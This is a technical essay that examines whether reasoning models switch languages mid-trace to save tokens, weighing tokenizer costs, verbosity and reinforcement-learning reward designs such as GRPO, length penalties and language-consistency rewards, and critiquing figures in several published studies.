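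In one of its examples, Qwen 3 simplifies √242. When reasoning in English, it factors 242 into 2 × 11 × 11 and reaches 11√2. It then squares 11√2 to confirm that the result is 242, repeats the factorization, tries dividing by 11 first to see if the answer changes, and ends by stating that it sees no mistakes. When reasoning in Chinese, it factors the number, takes 11 out of the root and stops. Both answers are correct, but the extra checks would make the English trace longer under any tokenizer.

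Translation can shorten a text, which weakens the translation test. A model translating several thousand tokens of rambling reasoning may drop repetitions and filler, so the translation could be too short even if the original contained as much as an English trace. The researchers could have measured this effect by translating English traces into another language and back, or by having GPT-4o rewrite them in English. Without this check, the size of the verbosity effect remains uncertain.

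The tokenizer alone probably doesn't explain the token counts of R1's Korean traces. For it to do so, Korean would have to take 0.56 times as many tokens as English for the same mathematical text, but it takes 1.55 times as many for ordinary prose.

The test also covers only problems that the model solved at least once in both languages. This makes the comparison fairer, but it excludes problems that the model could solve only in English, and longer reasoning might have mattered most on those problems.

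In a second comparison, the researchers asked GPT-4o to choose the better of two correct solutions, one from an English trace and one translated from another language. On MATH500, GPT-4o chose R1's translated Spanish, Arabic and Korean traces in more than 90 per cent of the cases where it gave a consistent preference. It chose the translated Chinese traces in only 55.7 per cent, which is not significantly more than half. Conciseness was one of the criteria, so these preferences partly reflect length. Still, a near-tie for Chinese is to be expected if R1's Chinese traces have almost the same content as its English ones, as the verbosity ratios of 0.86 to 0.94 imply.

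### Accuracy and averaging problems

The abstract of *EfficientXLang* states that reasoning outside English preserves accuracy. The main measure behind this claim is lenient, because it counts a problem as solved if at least one of four attempts is correct and in the assigned language. In the version published at EMNLP, a language technology conference, R1 scores 0.87 in English, 0.83 in Chinese and 0.79 in Korean on this measure. The earlier preprint has the same token counts but somewhat higher scores, including 0.90 for English.

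Single attempts show larger losses on hard problems. On MATH500, R1's accuracy is 0.74 or 0.75 in every language. On AIME 2025, it is 0.66 in English, 0.55 in Chinese and 0.46 in Korean. Dividing the mean trace length by this accuracy gives a rough number of tokens per correct answer:

- English: 7,979 / 0.66 = about 12,100
- Chinese: 6,349 / 0.55 = about 11,500
- Korean: 4,167 / 0.46 = about 9,100

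On AIME 2025, reasoning in Chinese saves 20 per cent of tokens per trace but only about 5 per cent per correct answer. Reasoning in Korean saves 48 per cent per trace and about 25 per cent per correct answer.

Some of the work missing from the shorter traces may have been useful. Across the eight languages, R1 tended to be more accurate on AIME 2025 in those where its traces were longer, with a correlation of 0.89 between accuracy and mean trace length. On AIME 2024, the correlation was only 0.24. R1 may also be less capable in some languages, which could make its traces both shorter and less accurate.

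The largest token savings in the paper are the least reliable. QwQ-32B appears to save 88 per cent in Spanish and 90 per cent in Korean, with traces averaging 746 and 616 tokens against 6,249 in English. But it used the assigned language in only about 6 per cent of these attempts. If the averages had included the other 94 per cent, and those were English traces of normal length, both averages would be close to 6,000. They therefore probably cover only the few traces in the assigned language, which may come mostly from easy problems that need little reasoning in any language.

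The same problem affects Qwen 3's 73 per cent saving in Spanish to a lesser degree, since only 58 per cent of those traces were in Spanish. It affects R1's results much less, because nearly all of R1's traces were in the requested language.

The tables also contain errors. Both versions give the same 32 accuracy figures for Qwen 2.5 as for Qwen 3, so at least one set must be wrong. In the breakdown of Qwen 2.5 by problem set, the column headed "Chinese" shows the score falling by 41 to 78 per cent, while the overall table shows a fall of 3.8 per cent.

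R1's published mean for English is 3,816 tokens, but a plain average of its English means on the four problem sets is 4,648. The plain average for Chinese is 3,665, which is again 0.79 times the English figure, so the ratio seems sound even if the weighting behind the published means is unclear.

### Longer traces from Claude

*mmPISA-bench* shows the opposite pattern for one commercial model family. Sapenov and Savelka ran its 25 school-test questions five times at each of five reasoning-effort settings, and counted the tokens that Claude and GPT-5.1 produced in response to prompts in 43 languages. Claude's responses were longer in languages where the question took more tokens, with a correlation of 0.950 between input and output token counts, and English used the fewest tokens. For GPT-5.1, the correlation is 0.334.

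The token premium seems to explain most of the variation in Claude's output length between languages, but very little of the variation in GPT-5.1's. Based on the squared correlations, a straight-line relationship with input length accounts for about 90 per cent of the variation for Claude and about 11 per cent for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1's input premium was highest in Greek, at 1.84, but its output ratio was highest in Icelandic, at 1.51.

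Thai questions had an input premium of 2.71, and Claude's responses to them used 2.01 times as many tokens as its responses to English questions. If Claude reasoned entirely in Thai, its verbosity ratio was 2.01 / 2.71 = 0.74, so it wrote about a quarter less than in English, a reduction far too small to offset the premium. Input and output together cost 2.22 times as much for Thai as for English, and Claude's accuracy was 5.1 percentage points lower on the Thai questions.

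The calculation for Thai is uncertain, because Sapenov and Savelka did not assign a reasoning language. Claude sometimes reasoned in English about questions in Icelandic or Kazakh, and some of its reasoning about Kazakh questions was in Russian. If Claude expressed about 41 per cent of its reasoning on Thai questions in English, the output ratio would be 2.01 even with no difference in verbosity:

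0.59 × 2.71 + 0.41 × 1 = 2.01

The weak correlation for GPT-5.1 could have a similar cause. Its reasoning is hidden, but if much of it is in English regardless of the question's language, the input premium would have little effect on output length. The researchers suggest instead that GPT-5.1's verbosity varies by language. Token counts alone can't show which explanation is right.

The difference from R1 may also come from the tasks. Claude averaged 355 output tokens on the mathematics questions and 325 on the reading questions, while R1 averaged thousands on competition problems. Long traces contain more repeated checks and abandoned attempts that could be left out, so their verbosity can vary more.

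### Chinese and English prompts for programming tasks

Ren and colleagues reported prompt-token ratios for programming tasks of 1.28 for MiniMax-2.7, 1.09 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.98 for GLM-5. Each model attempted 50 tasks in both languages. Readers could take these ratios as evidence that Chinese saves few or no tokens in practice.

The published figures cannot support that conclusion. The number of completed runs differed between languages, and multiplying the tokens per task by the number of runs gives almost exactly the same total for both:

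| Model | English prompt tokens | Chinese prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-2.7 | 298,720 × 50 = 14,936,000 | 382,974 × 39 = 14,935,986 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 84,347 × 50 = 4,217,350 | 91,681 × 46 = 4,217,326 |
| GLM-5 | 1,417,012 × 48 = 68,016,576 | 1,388,094 × 49 = 68,016,606 |

Rounding explains the small differences between the totals. Two separate sets of runs would almost never produce matching totals, let alone for three models, so the researchers most likely divided one total by two different run counts. The ratios would then come only from the run counts, with 50/39 = 1.28 for MiniMax-2.7 and 50/46 = 1.09 and 48/49 = 0.98 for the other two models. They would reflect how many runs failed, so they are not evidence for or against a token saving in Chinese.

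Reasoning tokens have the same problem. For MiniMax-2.7, they rise from 22,368 per task in English to 28,677 in Chinese, again a ratio of 1.28. For GLM-5, they fall from 87,474 to 85,688, again a ratio of 0.98. No reasoning tokens were recorded for GPT-5.4-mini.

Even if the totals were correct, prompt token counts would be poor evidence about reasoning. A programming agent calls the model many times, and some providers count the whole conversation so far as a new prompt on each call, so the prompt total can grow because the agent takes more turns, even if the model reasons no more on each one. A model given a Chinese prompt also may not reason in Chinese.

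The excluded runs also affect the success rates. Ren and colleagues left out runs that ended in errors or empty answers, which they think happened because the Chinese prompts pushed the models towards their token limits. MiniMax-2.7 solved 33 of 50 tasks in English (66 per cent) and 24 of the remaining 39 in Chinese (61.5 per cent). If the 11 excluded Chinese runs count as failures, its success rate in Chinese falls to 48 per cent.

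Their separate tokenizer counts do not depend on any of these runs, but they measure the premium, not the length of a trace.

### Why character counts mislead

Some comparisons of trace length seem to show a much larger advantage for Chinese. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, studied how language affects models' moral judgements. Nine reasoning models judged 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection. The researchers varied the language of the dilemma and the language of the reasoning separately. They report that the Chinese traces were about a quarter as long as the English ones.

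This figure has no stated unit, but it probably refers to characters. According to the survey by Petrov and colleagues, Chinese needs about 0.34 times as many characters as English for the same sentences. The writing system would therefore account for most of a fourfold difference in characters.

Converting characters into tokens requires the average number of characters per token in each language:

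token ratio = character ratio × (English characters per token / Chinese characters per token)

The informal figures for GPT-4o's tokenizer are 4.75 characters per token in English and 1.33 in Chinese. At those rates, a Chinese trace with 75 per cent fewer characters than its English equivalent would have only 11 per cent fewer tokens (0.25 × 4.75 / 1.33 = 0.89).

With the older ChatGLM3-6B tokenizer, for which Ren and colleagues measured 2.69 and 2.16 characters per token, the result is 0.25 × 2.69 / 2.16 = 0.31. This is probably too low for moral reasoning, because the texts were bug reports full of program code, and Latin letters in the code raise the average number of characters per token in the Chinese versions. Depending on the tokenizer, the same character ratio can correspond to a small token saving or a very large one.

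The decomposition gives a better estimate. If the same content takes 0.34 times as many characters in Chinese and the traces had 0.25 times as many, the verbosity ratio is 0.25 / 0.34 = 0.74. Multiplying this by the premium gives 0.74 × 0.84 = 0.62 on DeepSeek's tokenizer and 0.74 × 1.13 = 0.83 on GPT-4o's. DeepSeek-R1 was one of the nine models, so a saving of about 38 per cent is plausible for it. However, the fourfold figure is an average, and R1's own ratio may differ. On these numbers, verbosity contributes more to the saving than the tokenizer does, even on DeepSeek.

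Li and colleagues say the length difference may be a problem for their results. Shorter rationales tended to come with more lenient verdicts, so a model that seemed to apply different moral standards in Chinese may have done so partly because it reasoned less. As with R1 on the hard mathematics problems, a shorter trace may leave out some of the reasoning.

### Shorter traces without changing language

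In *Does the Linguistic Register of Thinking Matter?*, Li and Zhou (2026) asked whether a model could save tokens by reasoning in Classical Chinese instead of modern Chinese. Classical Chinese is the terse literary form that writers in China used until the early twentieth century. The experiment shows how much a trace can shrink when the tokenizer stays the same and the model still reasons in Chinese.

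They had a large Qwen model rewrite the reasoning traces for 10,000 problems from modern Chinese into Classical Chinese, which shortened the average trace from 1,458 characters to 421. They then trained a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, on the rewritten traces. To separate the effect of Classical Chinese from the effect of brevity in general, they trained a second copy of the model on concise modern Chinese versions of the same traces, with the same training settings.

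The main test consisted of 588 Chinese questions in 14 subjects, with limits of between 1,024 and 6,144 tokens per response. At the highest limit, the results were:

| Model | Mean output tokens | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3,390 | 58.8 |
| Trained on Classical Chinese | 468 | 55.6 |
| Trained on compact modern Chinese | 274 | 53.4 |

Classical Chinese cut the output by 86 per cent, but the control, compact modern Chinese, cut it by 92 per cent. Compact writing therefore more than accounts for the saving. Classical Chinese responses took 1.7 times as many tokens as compact modern ones. The tokenizer may be part of the reason, since classical characters and phrases that are rare in modern text are less likely to have their own tokens. Li and Zhou describe Classical Chinese as a trade-off, with slightly longer traces but modestly higher accuracy than compact modern Chinese.

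Both trained models also learned from 10,000 worked solutions, so they differ from the original in more than style, and comparing them with each other is cleaner than comparing either with the original. However, Chinese saves 16 per cent of tokens on DeepSeek's tokenizer even at the most favourable premium, while a terser style reduced output by around 90 per cent without a change of language. A model under pressure to write shorter traces could therefore save far more by writing less than by switching from English to Chinese.

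The shorter style had a clear advantage when the token limit was low. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the original model left 87.5 per cent of the questions unanswered, usually because it ran out of tokens while still reasoning, and got only 11.4 per cent right. The models trained on Classical and compact modern Chinese got 52.9 and 52.2 per cent right. With 6,144 tokens, the original model scored higher than both, even though it still left 14.3 per cent of the questions unanswered, so the compact traces probably left out some useful reasoning.

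## Whether training rewards a model for choosing the cheaper language

A language's lower token count can affect training only if shorter traces earn more reward or receive more weight, which depends on the details of the training algorithm.

### How GRPO scores an attempt

DeepSeek trained R1 with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used RLVR algorithm. It used the same algorithm for R1-Zero, an earlier model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples. As *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes it, GRPO handles each question in four steps:

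1. The model writes a group of G attempts. DeepSeek used 16.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward r, for example 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The algorithm converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better the attempt did than the rest of its group.
4. Training makes the tokens of attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those of attempts with a negative advantage less probable. A clipping rule limits the size of each change.

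The advantage of attempt i is:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here mean(r) and std(r) are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose a group has four attempts: a correct trace of 3,000 tokens in Chinese, a correct trace of 3,800 tokens in English, and two wrong ones. The two lengths are close to R1's averages in those languages. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Both correct traces get an advantage of +1, although the Chinese one is 800 tokens shorter.

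R1-Zero's reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for placing the reasoning and the answer inside the required tags. Neither part depends on the language or the number of tokens, so a reward like this gives no advantage to a language that needs fewer tokens. Length can still affect training if developers add a length penalty to the reward, cut off long attempts, or use an algorithm that divides by the length of the trace.

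### A penalty for length

The French company Mistral used a length penalty for its first reasoning models. In *Magistral* (2025), the penalty for a trace of N tokens is:

- 0 if N is at most T
- −0.1 × (N − T) / C if N is between T and T + C
- −0.1 if N is above T + C

T is the length at which the penalty starts, and C is the range over which it grows. Mistral first set T at about 16,000 tokens and later raised it to 24,000 and then 32,000. The traces of 3,000 and 3,800 tokens are both far below even the first setting, so neither is penalized. At its maximum, the penalty removes only a tenth of the reward for a correct answer in the right format.

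A penalty that starts at the first token would affect ordinary traces too. Suppose training subtracts 0.01 from the reward for every 1,000 tokens, and the two wrong attempts in the example have 3,400 tokens each. The Chinese trace then receives a reward of 0.970 and the English one 0.962. Their advantages are 1.008 and 0.992, a difference of less than 2 per cent.

The same penalty has a much larger effect when every attempt is correct. In a group with two Chinese traces of 3,000 tokens and two English ones of 3,800, the Chinese traces get a reward of 0.970 and the English ones 0.962, with a mean of 0.966 and a standard deviation of 0.004. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so the Chinese traces get an advantage of +1 and the English ones −1, even though their rewards differ by only 0.008. A penalty a hundred times smaller would produce the same advantages. On questions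 that a model always solves, GRPO with an early length penalty could therefore strongly favour the language that uses fewer tokens.

This effect occurs only if the algorithm divides by each group's standard deviation. Mistral instead divides by the standard deviation across a larger batch of attempts, which does not magnify small differences. The penalty also favours any shorter trace, whatever its language, and Li and Zhou's experiment suggests that writing tersely saves far more tokens than switching languages.

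On harder questions, using a language that takes fewer tokens increases reward only if the saving outweighs any loss of accuracy. R1's Chinese traces on AIME 2025 were about 1,630 tokens shorter than its English ones, but 11 percentage points less accurate. With a penalty of 0.01 per 1,000 tokens, the shorter traces add about 0.016 to the reward, while the lower accuracy reduces it by 0.11. The penalty would have to be nearly seven times as large for Chinese traces to receive more reward. On MATH500, where R1 was about equally accurate in both languages, a small penalty could be enough.

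Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 may have had a penalty that mattered for ordinary traces. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that it trained the model from scratch, without distillation from other companies' models, so the model did not learn to switch by imitating their traces. According to Summarised Essays' *mai thinking 1 building a hill climbing machine* (2026), a third-party summary, the reward was:

R = R_task + w_lang × R_lang − w_len × R_len

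The three terms cover the task, the language and the length, and the weights w_lang and w_len set how much the last two count. The summary doesn't give the weights or the length at which the penalty starts, so the strength of the pressure is unknown.

### A limit on the length of an attempt

Developers also limit how many tokens an attempt may use. An attempt that reaches the limit before giving an answer receives no reward for correctness. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek set the limit at 32,768 tokens and doubled it to 65,536 after 8,200 training steps. Both traces in the example finish long before either limit, so neither affects them.

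Near the limit, the choice of language can determine whether the model gets the answer right. Assume that a whole Chinese trace takes 0.92 times as many tokens as an English trace with the same steps, the ratio estimated earlier for DeepSeek's tokenizer when half of the trace is language-neutral. Reasoning that takes 34,000 tokens in English would then take 31,280 in Chinese. Under the lower limit of 32,768 tokens, the English attempt fails and the Chinese one can succeed. This applies only to reasoning that would take between 32,768 and about 35,600 tokens in English. Outside that range, the language doesn't change whether the trace fits within the limit.

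*DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's accuracy and response length jumped when the limit on response length doubled. The old limit had probably been cutting off useful reasoning, so it may have created some pressure to shorten the longest traces. Doubling the limit would have reduced that pressure.

Unfinished traces can also get low scores when a learned reward model, not an automatic check, scores the responses. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a paper on a family of Nvidia models, explains that if the reasoning never ends properly, the reward model receives the whole unfinished response. Such responses typically score poorly, which in effect penalises very long reasoning.

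### Dividing by the length of the trace

The original version of GRPO introduces a length effect even without a penalty or a limit. It averages over the tokens of each trace before averaging over the group, so the push on each token is roughly the advantage divided by the length of the trace:

push per token = A_i / N_i

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identified this as a bias. In the example, each token of the correct Chinese trace gets a push of 1/3,000, and each token of the correct English trace gets 1/3,800. The push is 27 per cent stronger for every token in the Chinese trace, including the one where the trace first switched to Chinese.

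For wrong answers, the division has the opposite effect. If two wrong traces each have an advantage of −1 and lengths of 3,000 and 3,800 tokens, training discourages the longer one less. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) notes that GRPO therefore tends towards shorter responses when it trains only on correct attempts and longer ones when it trains only on wrong ones.

Normal training uses both correct and wrong traces, and the advantages in a group always sum to zero. If two languages produce correct answers equally often, and correct and wrong traces within each language are equally long, the effects on correct and wrong traces cancel on average. Dividing by length then gives no overall benefit to the language that needs fewer tokens.

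Wrong traces tend to be longer than correct ones, which leaves a small net push towards the language that needs fewer tokens. In *R²PO* (2026), a model tested on 100 school mathematics problems before training averaged 281 tokens for wrong answers and 212 for correct ones. If the ratio of wrong to correct length were the same in both languages, the net push would be about a quarter of the push from the correct traces alone. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) also describes the length bias in GRPO as not very significant, because the contributions of correct and wrong attempts generally balance. It finds a larger effect in GSPO, a related algorithm that compares the probabilities of whole sequences.

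The measured effects on length appear mainly in wrong answers. After 100 steps of GRPO, correct answers in the *R²PO* test still averaged 212 tokens, while wrong ones had grown from 281 to 295. This is weak evidence because the problems were easy and the test covered only early training. *RL in Name Only* (2025) found a similar pattern with a simpler training method, which produced longer outputs when it used both correct and wrong responses than when it used only correct ones.

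Some developers don't divide by the length of each trace. Mistral divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which gives every token the same weight. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't divide by trace length either, though published formulas don't always match the code. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm whose formula has no such division, and found that all five divided by response length.

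### Traces usually grow during training

Traces often become longer during RLVR, whereas they should become shorter if it generally favoured saving tokens. R1-Zero's average response length rose steadily during training, while its accuracy on AIME 2024 went from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Words associated with checking, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", became five to seven times as frequent.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO and with their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, which removes the divisions by trace length and by the group's standard deviation. Responses grew longer at first under both. Under GRPO they kept growing after reward gains slowed, while Dr. GRPO prevented much of this growth and made wrong answers substantially shorter. Because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either one, but it gives no sign that standard GRPO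 trains a model to use fewer tokens.

*Magistral* offers a reason for the growth. Mistral altered the weights of a trained model to produce versions that wrote longer or shorter responses, then measured their reward on 512 prompts. Between average lengths of 1,500 and 8,000 tokens, each doubling of length raised the reward by about the same amount. Mistral wanted the traces to keep growing, so it raised its length limits during training. In its prompt, Mistral also told the model it could be "as long as you want".

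Training lengthens traces overall, but it could still favor a language that needs fewer tokens. A model can write more steps while using fewer tokens for each, and under a fixed token limit, such a language leaves room for more steps. Tokenizer efficiency could therefore explain language switching even in very long traces.

Researchers could test this by training copies of one model with different token limits or length penalties and counting the language switches in each. None of the studies discussed here reports such an experiment. Liu and colleagues changed the length bias, but they compared length and accuracy, not language. DeepSeek came close to a natural experiment when it doubled R1-Zero's token limit at step 8,200. If the lower limit had been causing switches, they should have become rarer after that, at least in the longest traces.

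### Switching at different stages of training

*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* compares models from successive training stages on MATH500. After pre-training, developers usually apply supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates selected responses, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people tend to prefer. Reasoning models also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The table shows the results for Chinese prompts, with the share of tokens in a language other than Chinese in the last column.

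| Model | Latest stage | Problems with a switch (%) | Tokens between switches | Tokens in another language (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pre-training | 14.8 | 668 | 1.42 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning and RLHF | 8.8 | 1,987 | 0.23 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | RLVR | 77.4 | 217 | 4.28 |
| QwQ-32B | RLVR | 29.2 | 586 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Fine-tuning and RLHF | 8.4 | 3,575 | 0.08 |
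| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RLVR | 10.9 | 7,049 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | RLVR | 27.1 | 688 | 0.38 |

Models switched languages on the most problems after RLVR and on the fewest after fine-tuning and RLHF. The paper attributes the low rates to the selected responses and human preferences, which both favour text in a single language. RLVR then leaves the reasoning unconstrained.

Part of the increase comes from longer traces, which have more places to switch. The researchers prompted the earlier models to write long responses, but Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct still averaged only 672 tokens on Chinese prompts, against 1,580 for QwQ-32B-Preview. Length can't explain the whole gap, because QwQ-32B-Preview also switched about nine times as often per token. The later QwQ-32B switched only slightly more often per token than Qwen2.5-32B, which was only pre-trained.

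R1-Zero doesn't fit the pattern. It had the longest gaps between switches in the table, even though its training didn't reward staying in one language and DeepSeek lists language mixing among its faults. The researchers suggest this may be because they used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. If a Chinese token had a 60 per cent probability and an English one 40 per cent, greedy decoding would pick Chinese every time, while ordinary sampling would pick English 40 per cent of the time. DeepSeek used ordinary sampling when it trained R1-Zero.

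The last column partly reconciles the two accounts. R1-Zero switched less often than R1 but wrote about twice the share of its tokens in another language, so it stayed in that language longer when it switched.

The comparison also does not control for differences in the models' training data or other training stages. The paper describes its claim that RLVR promotes language mixing as preliminary.

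A second experiment in the paper follows one model through training, which removes some of these differences. It uses checkpoints of Tina, a small model that other researchers had trained with GRPO from a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of R1. The checkpoints answered MATH500 questions in English:

| Training step | Responses with a switch (%) | Mean score with a switch | Mean score without a switch |
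|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 0.438 | 0.281 |
| 400 | 65.6 | 0.524 | 0.386 |
| 600 | 57.8 | 0.662 | 0.407 |
| 800 | 73.4 | 0.681 | 0.441 |
| 1,200 | 85.9 | 0.555 | 0.611 |
| 1,800 | 100 | 0.688 | none left |
| 2,400 | 100 | 0.688 | none left |

Up to step 800, responses with a switch scored between 0.14 and 0.26 higher than responses without one. GRPO gives higher-scoring responses a larger advantage, so it would have made switching more common. This effect comes from correct answers, so it could occur even if switching saved no tokens. Using fewer tokens could have contributed only by helping the model reach correct answers. The paper doesn't compare the lengths of the two groups of responses.

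At step 1,200, the responses without a switch scored higher, which contradicts the paper's statement that switched responses did "consistently" better. The percentages are all multiples of 1/64, so each checkpoint probably produced 64 responses, and the score without a switch at that step would be based on only nine. The rise to 100 per cent is also surprising because two larger distilled versions of R1 never switched on English prompts, so Tina may be unusual.

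### Languages the model rarely writes

RLVR can reinforce only what a model already writes in some of its attempts. If all 16 attempts at a question are in English, an extra reward for Chinese adds zero to each of them, so the advantages stay the same and the extra reward doesn't affect what the model learns from that question.

Jinnai (2026), in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, ran into this limit while trying to build a model that reasons in Japanese. He fine-tuned Qwen-3-8B on a small amount of Japanese reasoning, then applied GRPO with a reward that summed separate terms for the correct format, reasoning in Japanese and a correct answer. Only 6 of 192 sampled traces contained Japanese after 4,000 steps, and the same number did after 15,000. Japanese appeared only where the task explicitly asked for it.

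The same procedure worked on a version of Qwen-3-8B that other researchers had trained further on a large amount of Japanese text. That model reached 100 per cent Japanese reasoning within a few hundred steps. Jinnai concludes that the language reward works only if the model already produces enough Japanese to reinforce.

Another result in the paper complicates this conclusion. Before Jinnai trained it, Qwen-3-8B produced Japanese in 33 to 43 per cent of its traces on three sets of Japanese questions. However, Jinnai counted a trace as Japanese if it contained even one character of hiragana, one of the Japanese scripts, so many of those traces may have been in another language and merely quoted the question.

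In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) report results that support that reading. They trained nine models in 11 languages and rewarded reasoning in the language of the prompt only where the model, before this training, already used that language in at least 2.5 per cent of its traces. For Qwen3-8B, Chinese, German and Russian met the threshold, but Japanese did not. For most of the already fine-tuned Qwen3 models, only English and Chinese did.

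The language reward was very effective in models that met the 2.5 per cent threshold. After 500 steps, models rewarded for using the prompt's language did so in 94.9 per cent of traces when tested in the language they were trained in. Dobler and colleagues chose the threshold in advance, so it is not a measured minimum.

A long training run can reinforce behaviour that is much rarer than that. R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts. If one in 1,000 had used Chinese for an English question, there would have been about 5,300 such attempts, in less than 2 per cent of the groups. A strong reward could make Chinese more common from that starting point, but a saving of a few hundred tokens probably could not if it earned little or no extra reward. Training is even less likely to reinforce a switch to languages such as Thai or Hindi, which a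 model may almost never use when reasoning about an English question.

### Rewards for staying in one language

Many developers reward the model directly for keeping to one language, which can outweigh any pressure from token costs. *DeepSeek-R1* defines its language-consistency reward as:

R_language = number of words in the target language / number of words in the trace

DeepSeek added this directly to the rest of the reward. If the target language in the example of four attempts is English, and both wrong traces are in English, then with 1 point for a correct answer, the rewards are 2 for the correct English trace and 1 for each of the others. The correct English trace gets an advantage of +1.73, and the other three get −0.58. Training therefore discourages the correct Chinese trace as much as each wrong one.

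Short switches reduce the reward far less. A trace with 1 per cent of its words in another language loses only 0.01 of the reward. This may be why R1 still switched languages on 27.1 per cent of Chinese problems but wrote only 0.38 per cent of its tokens in another language.

DeepSeek tested the language consistency reward on a 7-billion-parameter distilled version of R1. Consistency fell gradually during training without the reward and stayed stable with it. With the reward, accuracy was about the same in mathematics and slightly lower in coding, though DeepSeek shows the size of the loss only in a chart. The test model was built on Qwen, whose tokenizers use about the same number of tokens for Chinese and English, so a large token saving is unlikely to explain a drift between those two languages.

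*Magistral* reports that in early experiments without language constraints, Mistral's models often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. Mistral then gave a response an extra 0.1 reward if the question, the reasoning and the answer were all in the same language. To check this, it removed mathematical notation and program code, then used a classifier to identify the language of each part. It also translated a tenth of its English problems into six other languages. Mistral reports very little switching and no loss of reasoning performance with both changes.

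For traces of ordinary length, Magistral's language bonus is 0.1 and its length penalty is zero, so switching to a language that needs fewer tokens would lower the reward. The model scored 73.6 per cent on AIME 2024 in English and between 63.7 and 69.3 per cent in the six other languages. Mistral suggests that the constraint on the reasoning language may have contributed to this gap, but also notes that the model had a similar gap before reasoning training. The gap therefore doesn't measure how much the language reward reduced accuracy.

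Dobler and colleagues measured more directly how much worse models perform when trained to reason in a language other than English. They trained the same models with a reward for reasoning either in English or in the language of the prompt. Models given the English reward did better by an average of 1.3 to 4.1 percentage points, depending on the model, on the languages used in training. The gap was much larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for Chinese, Japanese, French or German.

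Nvidia's penalty in *Nemotron-Cascade* is much harsher. During RLHF, if the prompt is entirely in English and the response contains any non-English tokens, the response gets the lowest score in the batch minus 10, however good it is otherwise. The penalty covers the reasoning as well as the final summary, so one Chinese word in either is enough to trigger it.

MAI-Thinking-1's reward also has a language term, but Summarised Essays describes it as measuring "language quality", which may not mean consistency. If the term does reward staying in one language, it would counteract the length penalty whenever another language took fewer tokens.

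These rewards make it hard to interpret how often released models switch languages. If R1 or Magistral rarely switches, the rest of its training may have created little pressure to switch, or the language reward may have suppressed switching. QwQ-32B may be a similar case. It switched on far fewer Chinese problems than the preview version, and *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* suggests that Alibaba may have added a language constraint between the two releases.

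## Which way models switch, and what each switch costs in tokens

The most direct test of the token-cost explanation is to take a switch that a model made and count the tokens it saved. This needs two counts from the model's own tokenizer:

D = N(passage as written) − N(same content in the surrounding language)

The passage starts where the trace changes language and ends where it changes back. The switch saved tokens if D is negative and used extra tokens if D is positive.

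The result depends on the translation, because a shorter synonym can change the sign of D. A fair count would use several translations, or the model's own wording for the same idea elsewhere in the trace. It would also use the text exactly as the model wrote it, because tokenizers often have separate tokens for a word with and without a leading space, and a model may omit that space when it puts an English word into a Chinese sentence.

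Even if switches reduce the token count on average, the test also needs a sample of places where the model could have switched but did not. Suppose 60 per cent of the mathematical terms in a trace take fewer tokens in English than in Chinese. A model that switched to English on terms at random would then save tokens in 60 per cent of its switches. Token count helps explain the switching only if the actual switches save tokens more often than switches in the sampled places would have.

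### How researchers detect switches

The count must exclude formulas and program code. Chinese and English geometry solutions both contain x, sin and ABC, so a program that treated these as English would find switches in nearly every Chinese solution and in no English one. Formulas also take the same tokens in either language, so including them would pull the average of D towards zero.

*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* detects language switches with a rule-based program. The program first removes formulas, digits, brackets, operators and Greek letters. It then marks each run of Chinese characters and each run of Latin letters, ignoring single letters, function names such as "cos", and short groups of capitals that usually name points or triangles. It records a switch wherever two neighbouring runs differ in language.

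Other studies work with larger or smaller units. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) classifies whole reasoning steps and leaves out those that contain only mathematics. Wang and colleagues identify the language of each line with a program called fastText. They label a line "unknown" when the program's confidence is below 0.5, which usually happens with lines that are mixed or mostly symbols. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* identifies the language of each word, with 93.3 per cent accuracy on a small test set.

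The number of switches a study finds depends on whether it labels words or lines. One trace contains the line "maybe我需要找到一个多项式 r(x)" ("maybe I need to find a polynomial r(x)"). The rule-based program finds a switch after "maybe", while a line-by-line method would probably label the whole line Chinese or unknown. A study of lines can therefore report that a model stays in Chinese when a study of words finds frequent switches in the same traces.

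The rules can also overcount switches from Chinese to English, because an unrecognised mathematical abbreviation counts as a switch in a Chinese trace but not in an English one. This error is probably small, since on the same problems the rules found switches in only 8.8 per cent of Chinese answers from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model without reasoning training, although its answers were also shorter.

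### The "undefined" example

The paper's one published token count comes from QwQ-32B-Preview. The model was converting the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates, and the usual formula for the angle divides by x, which is 0 here. Reasoning in Chinese, the model wrote that the division is "undefined", using the English word. That word is one token, while the Chinese alternatives 无意义 and 未定义 take two each:

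D = 1 − 2 = −1

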